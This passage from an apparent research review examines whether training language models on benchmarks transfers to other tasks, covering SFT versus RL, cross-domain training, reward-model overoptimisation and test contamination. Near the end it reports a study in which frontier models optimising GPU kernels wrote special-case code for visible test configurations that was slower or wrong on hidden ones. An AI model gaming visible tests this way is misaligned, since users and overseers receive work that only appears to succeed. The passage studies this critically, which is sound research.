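Huan and colleagues also tested over 20 released models that do well in maths. In their main comparison, all nine imitation-trained models have a negative index on non-reasoning tasks, while five of the six reinforcement-trained models have a positive one. Part of this difference comes from the starting models. Seven of the nine imitation-trained models started from versions that could already follow instructions, so they had more existing ability to lose, while all six reinforcement-trained models started from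 raw base models. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, scores 17.2 on HaluEval as a raw base model and 64.6 after instruction tuning.

The team's own experiment is better evidence because all its models share a starting point. A second pair of models, also trained from Qwen3-14B-Base but on problems that included subjects such as chemistry and business, supports its result. The model trained by imitation scored 31.7 on IFEval and the one trained by reinforcement learning scored 72.0, so broader problems did not fix imitation's poor transfer in this case.

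### Whether imitation memorises

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, published earlier in 2025 by Chu, Zhai and colleagues, compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) on a card game and a navigation task, each with a rule that changed between training and testing. In the card game, the model combines the values of four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, training used compass directions and the test used left and right. On the text version of the navigation task, RL raised accuracy under the new rule from about 81% to 92%, while further SFT lowered it to about 1%.

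A score that low suggests that the supervised model kept answering by the old rule. The test changed only one rule of a familiar task, so it was much closer to the training than a new task family would be. Chu and colleagues also found that supervised training helped prepare the model for reinforcement learning, because it taught the model to answer in a consistent format.

A popular explanation is that reinforcement learning changes the model less than imitation does. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model already sometimes produces, so it tends to settle on a solution near the model's existing behaviour. Imitation trains the model to match every word of another writer's answer, including stylistic choices that don't affect whether the answer is right.

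Huan and colleagues measured this drift with KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more. On maths problems, the reinforcement learning model's divergence from the base model was 0.084, compared with 0.372 for the ordinary imitation model. On IFEval, which is unlike anything in the training data, the figures were 0.019 and 0.283.

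Their other measure of drift supports the explanation less well. It tracks how far the average position of a model's internal activations moves during training, and this distance doesn't predict the damage to performance on non-reasoning tasks. On those tasks, the thinking imitation model moved 38.2 units and the reinforcement learning model 36.9, yet their average scores were 21.1 and 53.2. The ordinary imitation model moved 113.7 units and scored 29.0.

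*RL's Razor*, by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), found that how much a model forgot depended on how far it had drifted from the base model (measured by KL divergence). This held across many runs, whichever training method was used. In a small experiment, the researchers constructed correct example answers that were as close as possible to the base model's own behaviour. Supervised training on those answers caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. If this holds for large models, reinforcement learning protects other abilities because it usually causes less drift, and careful supervised training could do the same.

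*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) responds more directly to Chu and colleagues. It uses the same card game and adds Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The supervised models had seen only one wording of the instructions and learned to ignore it. When the researchers varied the instructions during training, the models also followed new rules. Adding worked reasoning to the training examples helped with harder puzzles, and supervised training with both changes matched or beat reinforcement learning.

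This agrees with T0, which also improved when trained on several wordings of each instruction, and with Spiesberger and colleagues' MBPP experiment, in which reworded problems transferred and exact copies did not. Reinforcement learning is probably the safer choice when the training problems are all alike. But these experiments mostly show that supervised training memorises when its examples are uniform, so the general claim that "supervised fine-tuning memorises" is too strong.

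### Which domains help which

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) examines how far transfer from reinforcement learning depends on which domain a model is trained on and which it is tested on. The researchers built a dataset called Guru with six domains: maths, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting what a program will do without running it) and questions about tables. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 examples from one domain at a time and tested each model on all six.

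Performance on maths, code and science improved whichever domain the model was trained on. Performance on logic, simulation and tables improved much less unless the training included them. Cheng and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5's pretraining included a great deal of maths, code and science, so training on almost any reasoning task brought out those abilities, while less familiar skills had to be learned. They did not measure what the pretraining data contained, but the pattern was much the same at both model sizes. Researchers who train a model on maths and test it on code and science are therefore testing for transfer in the domains where it is most likely to appear.

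Transfer also depended on difficulty. Training in other domains improved easy maths and code tests much more than it improved AIME (a hard American school maths competition) and LiveCodeBench. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems filtered for difficulty, rather than on unfiltered maths, raised AIME by 5.9 points and MATH by 2.8, but lowered HumanEval, an easy coding test, by 9.2. Scores on harder tests outside maths changed less, with LiveCodeBench down 0.4 and one of the two table tests up 3.5.

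Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, also used Qwen2.5-7B but found that maths training usually hurt coding. Their maths data came from a general problem collection and from Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Training the base model on Countdown alone lowered its average on two coding tests from 67.5 to 29.6. Training it on the general collection lowered the average to 60.6, because MBPP fell by 25.6 points while HumanEval rose by 11.9.

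Both tests ask for short Python functions, so a model that had become worse at coding should have lost points on both. A more likely cause is the prompt template, the fixed text around each question that specifies how to lay out the answer. Li and colleagues trained the base model on logic puzzles, and it then scored 3.0, 51.8 or 64.4 on MBPP, depending on which of three templates they used. With their standard template, the score apparently fell from 64.8 before training to 51.8, but with another template the trained model scored 64.4. The untrained model might also have done better with that template, so some real loss is possible. Still, changing the template can move these scores more than most of the training did.

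When Li and colleagues trained models on code, the base model's score on MATH fell from 56.4 to 50.8, but the instruction-tuned version's rose from 69.0 to 72.0. They traced many of the base model's failures outside coding to answers in the wrong format. Gains on new tasks can also come from learning the format. The base model scored 0.3 on a set of logic puzzles, and training on maths, code or other puzzles raised this to between 18 and 35. The instruction-tuned model scored 31.5 without any such training. Coding practice is unlikely to have taught the base model that much logic.

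*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) avoided some of this by starting from an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Its library has over 100 programs that generate problems and check the answers. The largest gains were in mathematical subjects. Training on games raised the algebra score by 21.8 points, from 23.8 to 45.6, and training on algorithmic tasks raised it by 29.1. The paper reports results for 16 pairs of training and test domains, but nearly half of the possible pairs are missing. Scores rose in 13 of the reported pairs and fell in three, none by more than 2.3 points.

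The gain in algebra from training on games is surprising because, in a separate experiment, training on a set of games raised the score on a held-out game only from 0 to 3.3. The model more likely learned to work step by step or to present its answers properly than learned a skill that helps with algebra but hardly at all with another game. It could probably already do a good deal of algebra once it worked or answered this way. The training also gave a small bonus for correct formatting.

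Gains on established benchmarks were smaller. Training on the library's maths problems raised Qwen's score on MATH by 9.7 points, but raised the score of a similarly sized Llama model by only 1.1. Both models gained 0.5 points on GSM8K. The standard error of each score was 0.7 points on MATH and 1.2 on GSM8K, so only Qwen's gain on MATH is clearly real.

Transfer is also mostly positive for tasks that involve images. In *Gym-V*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) trained each model on one of six categories of visual puzzle and tested it on held-out puzzles from all six. Scores rose in 25 of the 30 cases where the training and test categories differed. Training on geometry caused three of the five falls, lowering scores on algorithms, graphs and multi-step puzzles by 0.3 to 3.4 points. Meng and colleagues think that models trained on geometry learn to read an answer straight off the picture, which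 is the wrong approach to a task that needs several steps.

The researchers conclude that broad training transfers and narrow training can hurt. But their measure of how widely a category transfers includes the gain on that category itself. The cognition category (mental rotation, completing patterns) ranks first with a total of 33.1 points, but half of that is its own 16.7-point gain. Counting only gains on other categories, it drops to fifth of six. This count is a little unfair to cognition, because the cognition tests improved a lot under nearly any training, and every other category gets credit for that improvement. Geometry is last by both counts. The suite has ten cognition tasks and eight geometry tasks, so "broad" here reflects the researchers' judgement about the skills involved rather than the number of tasks.

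Transfer can also work in one direction but not the other. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, training on 2048, a game of sliding and merging tiles, raised the score on FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into holes, from 0.3 to 26.0. Training on FrozenLake lowered the score on 2048 from 0.2 to −2.5. So a single measure of two tasks' similarity could not predict how much each helps the other.

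### From one domain to several

None of these tables compares narrow training with broad training. Li and colleagues' experiments with mixed data come closer, because they also trained the base model on pairs of domains. For each domain, the table below shows how the model performed after training on one of the other two domains and after training on both.

| Domain left out | Base model | One other domain | The remaining domain | Both |
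|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 67.5 | 64.2 (maths) | 71.4 (puzzles) | 44.9 |
| Maths | 22.5 | 29.5 (puzzles) | 19.2 (code) | 32.1 |
| Puzzles | 9.1 | 22.4 (maths) | 22.6 (code) | 25.3 |

When the domain left out of training was maths or puzzles, training on the other two beat training on either one alone by about 3 points. When it was code, training on two did far worse than training on either one. The template may again be the cause, but either way, adding a second domain did not reliably protect performance on the third. Training on all three domains together gave the highest overall average, 56.6, but left no domain for an outside test.

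Cheng and colleagues' mixture has the same limitation. A model trained on all six of their domains did about as well in each as a model trained only on that domain, and sometimes better. The mixture had 3,000 examples per domain, as many as each specialised model was trained on, so it had six times as many in total. This is good evidence that the domains don't interfere much with one another, but it doesn't show how well the model would do in a domain it wasn't trained on.

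### Hundreds of training environments

The best evidence on breadth comes from *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026), which introduces 400 training environments. Each environment is a program that generates unlimited problems of one type and scores the answers. The tasks include sorting a list, solving a Sudoku, and finding a function with a given derivative. Many of the problem types come from programming contests, but the model has to work out the answer itself, without running code.

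Each environment starts with its simplest problems, and the program adds a harder level once the model gets 90% of the hardest current ones right. With fixed difficulty, training on easy problems eventually stalled because the model had nothing left to learn from them, and the model wasted most of its attempts when the range included very hard problems.

To study the effect of variety, the team set aside 50 environments at random and wrote a test of 2,500 problems from them. From the other 350, they built training sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, with each set containing all the smaller ones. They trained four models on each set with the same settings. One was a 7-billion-parameter base model, and the other three were 1.5-billion-parameter models that had already learned to reason. For all four, larger sets led to higher scores on the held-out environments.

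Even one environment can generate unlimited problems, so the models trained on few environments had enough data and lacked only variety. This makes the experiment close to the test needed to show that narrow tasks cause poor transfer. It also extends the result of Super-NaturalInstructions to reinforcement learning and to models that already follow instructions.

The researchers used only one nested series of sets, which is a weakness because training on a different single environment might have given better or worse results. Repeating the experiment with several random series would show how much this choice matters.

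A more serious concern is that the held-out environments may closely resemble the training ones. Zeng and colleagues call them out-of-distribution, and the model never practised those exact problem types, but the same team wrote all 400 environments in a similar style and picked the 50 held-out ones at random. A short stretch of the full list includes separate tasks about counting sequences, substrings, cycles in a graph and paths. The largest training set contains nearly three quarters of the environments available for training, so most held-out ones probably have a close relative in it. As the training set grows, it becomes more varied and also more likely to include a near match for each test. Holding out whole groups, such as every graph problem or every counting problem, would separate these two effects.

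In its other experiments, the team measured the average score on six established benchmarks from outside the suite: four in maths, LiveCodeBench, and BBEH, a set of logic and reasoning problems. They started from ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model that had almost stopped improving after over 20,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. Training it on all 400 environments for about 1,100 more GPU-hours raised its average by 3.37 points. Continuing with its original training data for 3,600 GPU-hours raised it by 0.49 points.

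This shows that training on artificial puzzles can improve scores on benchmarks that the puzzles were not written to resemble. It is weaker evidence that breadth helps, because the original data already covered maths, coding, logic, science and instruction following, with 136,000 problems in total. The model had trained on those problems many times, so new problems of almost any kind might have helped more than old ones. A run on new problems from a few environments, with the same compute, would show how much of the 3.37 points came from variety.

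### Broad practice against maths practice

Zeng and colleagues also compared broad and specialised training directly. They started from OpenThinker3-1.5B, which had learned to reason by imitation but had no reinforcement learning. They trained one copy on the 400 environments and another on DeepMath-103K, a collection of about 103,000 difficult maths problems, using the same settings and number of training steps. The broadly trained copy scored about 2 points higher on average across the six benchmarks.

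As expected, the broadly trained model was ahead on code and logic. More surprisingly, it also led on two of the four maths benchmarks and was about level on the other two, AIME papers from different years. The specialised model therefore had no clear advantage even in maths, where specialised training is usually expected to win.

Variety is only one possible reason for the difference, because the environments also adjusted their difficulty and the maths collection did not. Zeng and colleagues' experiments show that this adjustment helps even when the environments are the same. A fairer comparison would adjust the difficulty for both models or for neither. The experiment also compares broad training with specialising in a subject, rather than with training for a particular benchmark, because DeepMath-103K was not an attempt to raise a benchmark score.

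Comparisons with other groups' models are less favourable to broad training. Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the full Guru dataset, and it averages 43.3 over 17 tests. Three rivals from the same base model were trained on maths or on science and maths, and the best of them averages 35.4. But 15 of the 17 tests belong to Guru's six training domains. On one kind of logic puzzle that Guru includes, the Guru-trained model scores 39.4 and no rival scores above 1.0.

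Cheng and colleagues treat the remaining two tests, IFEval and the mixed benchmark LiveBench, as unseen. The 7-billion-parameter Guru model scores 35.8 on IFEval and 18.6 on LiveBench, below the rival trained on science and maths, which scores 39.6 and 19.8. The 32-billion-parameter Guru model leads two maths-trained rivals by at least 5.5 points on LiveBench, but is only 0.2 ahead of the better one on IFEval. So broad training gave these models a large lead on the kinds of task it covered and a small or uncertain lead on other kinds.

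Huan and colleagues report results for a similar pair of models. Their maths-only model and General-Reasoner, which another group trained on problems from many subjects, both started from Qwen3-14B-Base and used reinforcement learning. The maths-only model averages 53.8 in maths, 51.0 on other reasoning tasks and 53.2 on non-reasoning tasks, while General-Reasoner averages 40.0, 52.0 and 45.9. The maths-only model was about as good at other reasoning and better at non-reasoning tasks, so training on a broad set of subjects doesn't guarantee better transfer. The comparison doesn't show that maths is the better choice, because the two groups used different settings and amounts of training.

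### When more tasks don't help

Agents offer a further test because they can learn a procedure that applies to many subjects. In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) studied a harness, the software that controls what a model sees and runs its tools. Their harness keeps a long document outside the model's prompt. The model writes code that splits the document and sends each piece to a separate language model call.

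Training on one task improved performance on another when both could be solved by dividing up the work in the same way, even if their subjects were unrelated. For example, a model trained to find particular attitudes in Twitter posts got better at finding errors in transcripts of AI conversations. Without the harness, the same model improved on its training task but transferred poorly.

Transfer was much weaker when the tasks did not share a procedure. The team trained two models on short versions of six long-document tasks and tested them on eight harder benchmarks. The stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, improved from an average of 46.1 to 48.5. Most of that increase came from a 13.3-point gain on OOLONG, which is related to some of the shorter training tasks. Scores on the other seven benchmarks rose by an average of 0.8 points.

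Training raised the weaker model's average score with the harness by 7.0 points to 22.3, just under the 22.6 it had averaged without the harness. The model had mostly learned to use the harness, as had Shibaev and colleagues' SWE-agent models. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on a broader set of tasks and again found only weak transfer to the eight benchmarks.

Training aimed at the benchmarks worked best. The team had Claude Opus 5.5 study separate examples from each benchmark, work out a good way to divide the task, and write artificial tasks that called for the same approach with different content. Reinforcement learning on these tasks raised the stronger model's average to 52.9. Supervised training on successful runs did better, raising it to 58.5, though its examples came with hints about the right procedure. Both models learned procedures chosen for the eight benchmarks on which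 the team then scored them. Neither was tested on whether it could still handle a task that needed a different procedure.

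## Experiments that vary how hard a model is optimised

As a model is optimised harder for a benchmark, its scores on other tasks can rise as fast as its benchmark score, rise more slowly, level off, or peak and then fall. Most of the experiments so far compare a model before and after a single amount of training. A model that has gained four points on a new task may still be improving, or it may have gained eight points and then lost four. Distinguishing these cases requires scores at several levels of optimisation, such as the five settings of Kim and colleagues' pretraining filter.

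### How a learned reward rises and falls

The best-known curves of this kind come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which studied how far a developer can optimise a language model against an imperfect reward model before its answers get worse. Asking people to judge the answers at every stage would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters judged them instead. This "gold" model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on these choices, then optimised a language model against a proxy while tracking the gold model's score.

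They optimised the language model's answers against the proxy in two ways. In best-of-n, the model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. The other method was reinforcement learning with the proxy score as the reward. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell as optimisation increased, while the proxy score kept rising.

The horizontal axis of their curves is d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting model. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. The gain in true reward, R, then follows

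best-of-n: R = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b × log d)

The constants a and b are fitted to the data separately for each method. In the best-of-n curve, a is the initial gain in true reward per unit of distance, and b sets how quickly that gain shrinks. The reinforcement learning curve declines more gently because log d grows more slowly than d. Its formula doesn't hold very close to the starting model, where the slope would be infinite.

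The best-of-n formula expands to R = ad − bd², which has slope a − 2bd. The slope is zero at d = a/(2b), where true reward peaks at a²/(4b). At twice that distance, the whole gain is lost. For reinforcement learning, the same method gives a peak at d = e^(a/b − 1).

In an invented example, a is 1, b is 0.25, and the proxy score rises by 1.5 for each unit of d. Real proxy scores rose only roughly in a straight line.

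| Answers to choose from | KL | d | Proxy score | True reward | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 147 | 4 | 2 | 3.0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.33 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.75 | 3.75 | 0.17 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 6.0 | 0 | 6.00 | 0 |

True reward is highest with about 147 answers to choose from, and choosing among 22,000 is no better than choosing among six. The ratio starts to fall long before true reward does, so a falling ratio does not prove that further optimisation will lower true reward.

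Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. They explain the curve with Manheim and Garrabrant's variants of Goodhart's law. The difference between the proxy's slope and a (1.5 and 1 in the example) reflects regressional Goodhart, where part of the optimisation pressure selects for noise. Normally distributed noise alone would never make true reward fall, so they attribute the b term mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the proxy's training data, optimisation can keep lengthening answers well past the point where length helps.

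Larger proxies had a smaller b. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, though those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The size of the language model made little difference. Models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues later fitted the same kind of curve to methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods well, using another language model's judgements in place of true reward. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the evidence that performance rises and then falls is stronger than the evidence for the curve's exact shape.

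Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the height of the peak depends on the proxy's data. In their idealised model, the gain in true reward is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread of true reward among possible answers, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt. Moving further from the starting model stops helping once K exceeds the logarithm, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to guide the choice.

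They tested this by training proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best true reward closely tracked the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, although log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. If the best true reward were exactly proportional to the square root of log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. They used best-of-n and reweighted sampled answers, so the result still needs testing with full reinforcement learning.

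Optimising for a benchmark score should produce a different curve from optimising for a learned reward. A reward model estimates quality, and its estimates get worse on answers unlike its training examples. A program that checks a sum against the known answer stays accurate however much training changes the model, unless the program or the answer key has a flaw. A benchmark's weakness is that its questions may not represent the other work people want done.

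The gold score is also measured on the same prompts the model practised on, so when it falls, the model has become worse at the task it trained for. A model trained on a benchmark normally keeps that skill and may gain nothing on other tasks. With benchmark training, performance on new tasks therefore seems more likely to level off than to peak and fall, except where the model can exploit the scorer or where improving one ability weakens another.

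### More passes over the training tasks

*Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (Sarangi and Salam, 2025) reports the clearest case of levelling off. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, including when they are wrong. In a typical question, Anna leaves the room, Ben moves her keys, and the model has to say where Anna will look for them.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on three benchmarks, separately and in every combination, using 900 questions from each. HiToM consists of template stories with nested beliefs (what Anna thinks Ben thinks). FANToM uses conversations that people join and leave, and ExploreToM uses stories designed to be difficult. The researchers kept a fourth benchmark, OpenToM, out of training and used it to test transfer. The table gives the final scores for five of the eight models, including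 the untrained one, which was prompted to reason step by step.

| Trained on | HiToM | FANToM | ExploreToM | OpenToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.4 | 27.0 | 57.5 | 59.2 |
| HiToM | 82.9 | 18.5 | 56.9 | 59.9 |
| FANToM | 41.7 | 91.5 | 54.4 | 59.9 |
| ExploreToM | 37.1 | 14.5 | 85.1 | 60.0 |
| All three | 81.2 | 92.0 | 81.1 | 59.4 |

Over ten passes through the training data, accuracy on the trained benchmarks kept rising while average accuracy on the others stayed level or fell slightly. Training on a single benchmark eventually raised accuracy on that benchmark by 64.5 points for FANToM, 38.5 for HiToM and 27.6 for ExploreToM, with transfer ratios to OpenToM between 0.01 and 0.03. All seven trained models scored between 56.9 and 61.8 on OpenToM. OpenToM has about 600 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 2 points, and the differences between the models could all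 be noise.

The gain on FANToM may overstate what the model learned. The training questions have two options. If the test questions do too, the model's score of 27.0 before training was well below the 50 expected from guessing, and part of the gain could come from reversing a consistent mistake. FANToM also has questions about the same conversations that ask for a list of the people who know something. After training on FANToM alone, accuracy on these fell from 43.0 to 40.9. As in Shibaev and colleagues' tests on Django code, familiar material helped little when the task changed.

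Training on more benchmarks didn't improve results on OpenToM, where models trained on one, two and three benchmarks averaged 59.9, 60.0 and 59.4. Three may be too few to make a difference, since the Apple pretraining study also found little change between one target and five.

Some transfer did occur within HiToM, whose questions have four levels of nesting. The untrained model mostly did worse on deeper levels. After training on the first three levels, it scored 73.3%, 77.5% and 86.7% on those, and 94.2% on the fourth, which it had not been trained on. Sarangi and Salam think the model learned a pattern in the templates that works best for deeply nested questions. Their other runs support this. Training only on fourth-level questions lowered accuracy on the simplest ones from 65.8% to 35.0%, which would be surprising if the model had become better at reasoning about beliefs.

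Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, tracked models through up to 30 passes of supervised fine-tuning. In each of their puzzles, a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule, which the model must apply to another grid. A program generates many puzzles from each rule, so the team could test models on new puzzles built from the same rules as the training puzzles. As an outside test, they used the evaluation set of ARC-AGI, the hand-made benchmark that inspired the generated puzzles.

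The best accuracy on familiar families was 54.4% for Qwen3-1.7B, 32.8% for a Qwen1.5 model that uses only part of its network for each token, and 21.1% for a T5Gemma model. The next table shows each model's accuracy on ARC-AGI during training.

| Passes | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 | – | 0.25 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
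| Qwen1.5 | 0.25 | 2.75 | 1.25 | 2.75 | 1.5 | – | – | – | – | – |
| T5Gemma | 0.25 | 1.0 | 1.75 | 1.25 | – | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

The scores are multiples of 0.25, which fits a test of 400 puzzles. On that count, Qwen3 solved two puzzles, then 12, then one, then 14. The fall from 12 to one is probably more than chance, but the team didn't repeat its training runs, and another run might have risen and fallen at different times.

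ARC-AGI is also harder than the generated puzzles. The results are good evidence that transfer stayed very small throughout, but only weak evidence of when it peaks.

A more controlled test kept the rules the same and changed only the size of the grids. After training on small grids, Qwen3 scored 68.5 on new small grids and 24.3 on large ones. Training on more families of puzzle helped. When the team increased the number of families from 60 to 193 in six stages, Qwen3's accuracy rose from 39.3 to 51.6 on a fixed set of 50 families that every training set included. The larger sets also meant more training in total, so variety may not explain the whole gain.

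### More copies of the test

Putting the test set in the training data is the most direct way to raise a score. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on web text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, including the worked solutions.

The share of problems solved barely changed with up to 10 copies, rose sharply at around 100, and reached its ceiling with the most copies. When the team reworded the problems or changed their numbers, the largest model scored between 0.00% and 0.04% regardless of the number of copies, so the gain from memorising the test didn't carry over even to the same problems in other words.

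The model without any copies also scored 0.04% on the reworded problems, or two out of 5,000. That score could hardly fall, so these results couldn't reveal harm to mathematical ability. They could have revealed a large benefit, but there was none.

The shape of the curve depends on the measure. The team counted solved problems and also measured loss, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the words of the correct solutions. With a single copy of the test in the training data, almost all the models had a lower loss than the fitted curves predicted for unlimited training on clean text. Contamination therefore affected the models well before it showed in the number of problems solved.

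Later fine-tuning on MATH's separate practice problems reduced test loss for models trained on fewer than 10 copies of the test set and increased it for those trained on more. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the heavily contaminated models learned something general from the practice problems, but that forgetting memorised solutions raised their loss by more than this learning lowered it. A developer who saw only the rising loss might wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had made the model worse at maths.

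### Longer reinforcement learning

Very long reinforcement learning runs may provide counterexamples, in which more optimisation keeps improving performance on untrained tasks. ProRL trains models for thousands of steps on a mixture of maths, code, science, instruction following and Reasoning Gym puzzles. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter ProRL model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps. Its maths performance fell when they kept to the original 16 attempts per problem, but began to rise again when they used 512.

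Their explanation is that a single update makes the correct attempts in the sample more likely and the incorrect ones less likely, but also shifts the probability of answers the model didn't try. Correct answers among these can become less likely. A larger sample leaves fewer correct answers untried. The proof covers only one simplified step, though simulations over 1,000 steps gave the same pattern.

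A model that stops improving with more training steps has therefore not always reached the limit of what training can achieve. But the renewed gains were on the kinds of task that the model had practised, so they don't show that other abilities kept improving. Zeng and colleagues' experiment comes closer to showing this, because training on their new puzzle environments raised the scores of a ProRL model on outside benchmarks after it had nearly stopped improving. But those benchmarks tested maths, coding and logic, which the model had already practised at length. The result is stronger evidence for changing the training tasks than for training further on the old ones.

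### Selection against a visible test

Developers can also apply optimisation pressure without training a model, by generating candidates and keeping the one that scores best. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 to speed up kernels, small programs that run on a graphics chip, for 22 tasks in scientific computing and cryptography. In each of 10 to 15 rounds, a model proposed a new version, and the testing software measured it on a few visible configurations, such as particular grid sizes. The new version replaced the old one only if it scored higher. Gallego tested on a hidden configuration after the search ended.

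The searches produced 53 kernels that were at least 5% faster than the original on the visible configurations. Of these, 37 were also faster on the hidden configuration and 16 (30%) were not. Two of the 16 failures were harmless, because the hidden configuration already ran close to the hardware's limit. The other 14 had a real flaw. On one task, Opus 4.7 wrote a fast path for the value that every visible configuration used, which made the kernel 8.14 times as fast on those configurations but 10% slower on the hidden one. A kernel by Gemini was 36.5 times as fast but gave wrong answers on the hidden configuration.

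Some of the successes were also doubtful. Three task descriptions had accidentally revealed the hidden configuration, and four of the successful kernels contained code written specifically for it. Counting those four as failures and leaving out the two harmless cases gives 18 failures out of 53, or 34%. That is probably too harsh, because most of the new kernels still passed when Gallego removed those details and ran the searches again. The clearest exception was GPT-5.5, whose first kernel ran at 2.31 times the original speed on the hidden configuration and whose new one ran at 0.68 times.

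For three of the failures, Gallego plots both scores round by round. The scores move together until the special-purpose code appears. After that, the visible score keeps rising, while the hidden score drops below its starting level or the kernel fails the correctness check. The change is sudden, unlike the smooth rise and fall in Gao and colleagues' curves, and resembles the theoretical case of a rare exploit. An average over many searches could look like a gentle decline in transfer even if most searches transferred fully and a few failed in this way.

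Gallego chose those three as examples and ran each search once. When he repeated the search with the special fast path, the model found a different shortcut, and the kernel was again about 10% slower on the hidden configuration. Another of the original wins didn't recur. The failure rate is therefore approximate, but the results show that models can overfit to a visible test without being asked to cheat.

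Selection can also produce large gains that carry over to held-out cases. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents revised other agents over several rounds, guided by a visible development score. GPT-5.6 Sol raised an agent's held-out score on BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, from 4 to 35. Across all the runs, the revised agents did better than the originals on 175 held-out cases, worse on 125 and the same on 925.

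### A common scale for pressure

These studies measure optimisation pressure in training steps, copies of a test, filter strength or numbers of candidates, and these units can't be converted into one another. Even the same number of one unit can represent different amounts of pressure. A hundred copies of the MATH test set contain about 140 million tokens, roughly 2% of the training text for Schaeffer and colleagues' largest model and 20% for their smallest. Similarly, 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning apply a different amount of pressure with 16 attempts per problem than with 512.

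Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare how hard different methods optimise a model, even though researchers can calculate it for any method that changes a model's outputs. Reinforcement learning diverged much further from the starting model than best-of-n did for the same improvement. A model can also change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases the divergence without raising either score.

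For selection, information is another possible unit. Gallego proves a limit on how far a visible score can exceed the score expected on new items from the same source. With a test of N items and k bits of feedback, where one yes-or-no comparison is one bit, the excess is at most

√(((k + 1) × log 2 + log 20) / (2N))

as a share of the scoring range, with 95% confidence. For a benchmark of 500 items, ten comparisons allow an excess of up to about 10 percentage points, and 100 comparisons allow up to 27. These are worst cases, although Gallego also constructs a strategy whose excess grows at the same rate, with the square root of k/N. The limit doesn't cover out-of-distribution tasks, because it assumes that the new items come from the same source as the old ones.

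The gain on the targeted benchmark is probably the most practical common scale. When Gao and colleagues plotted true reward against the proxy score instead of KL divergence, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning began with a wider gap between proxy score and true reward and reached a higher peak in true reward. Researchers could plot scores on a new task family against the benchmark score in the same way, whether the pressure came from steps, copies or filters. The slope at any point would show how much transfer comes with the next benchmark point. The plot would be uninformative where the benchmark score is stuck near zero or 100%, but adding the loss on correct answers would help, since in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment the loss changed at doses too small to change the score.

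## Comparisons of released models

Studies of released models cover the systems people use, and many more of them than researchers could train for an experiment. But these models differ in size, age, data and how closely their developers tracked benchmark scores. Most developers also disclose little about their training. A low score on a new test can therefore have many causes. Researchers can rule out some of them by making the new test as similar to the old one as possible.

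### New tests built to match old ones

In 2019, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set by collecting and labelling 10,000 new images according to the original procedure. They then tested classifiers from several years of research on it. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the models hardly changed, and each extra point on the old images came with about 1.1 points on the new ones. The top models therefore lost slightly less than the others, whereas they should have lost the most if years of competition on the same test images had caused the drop.

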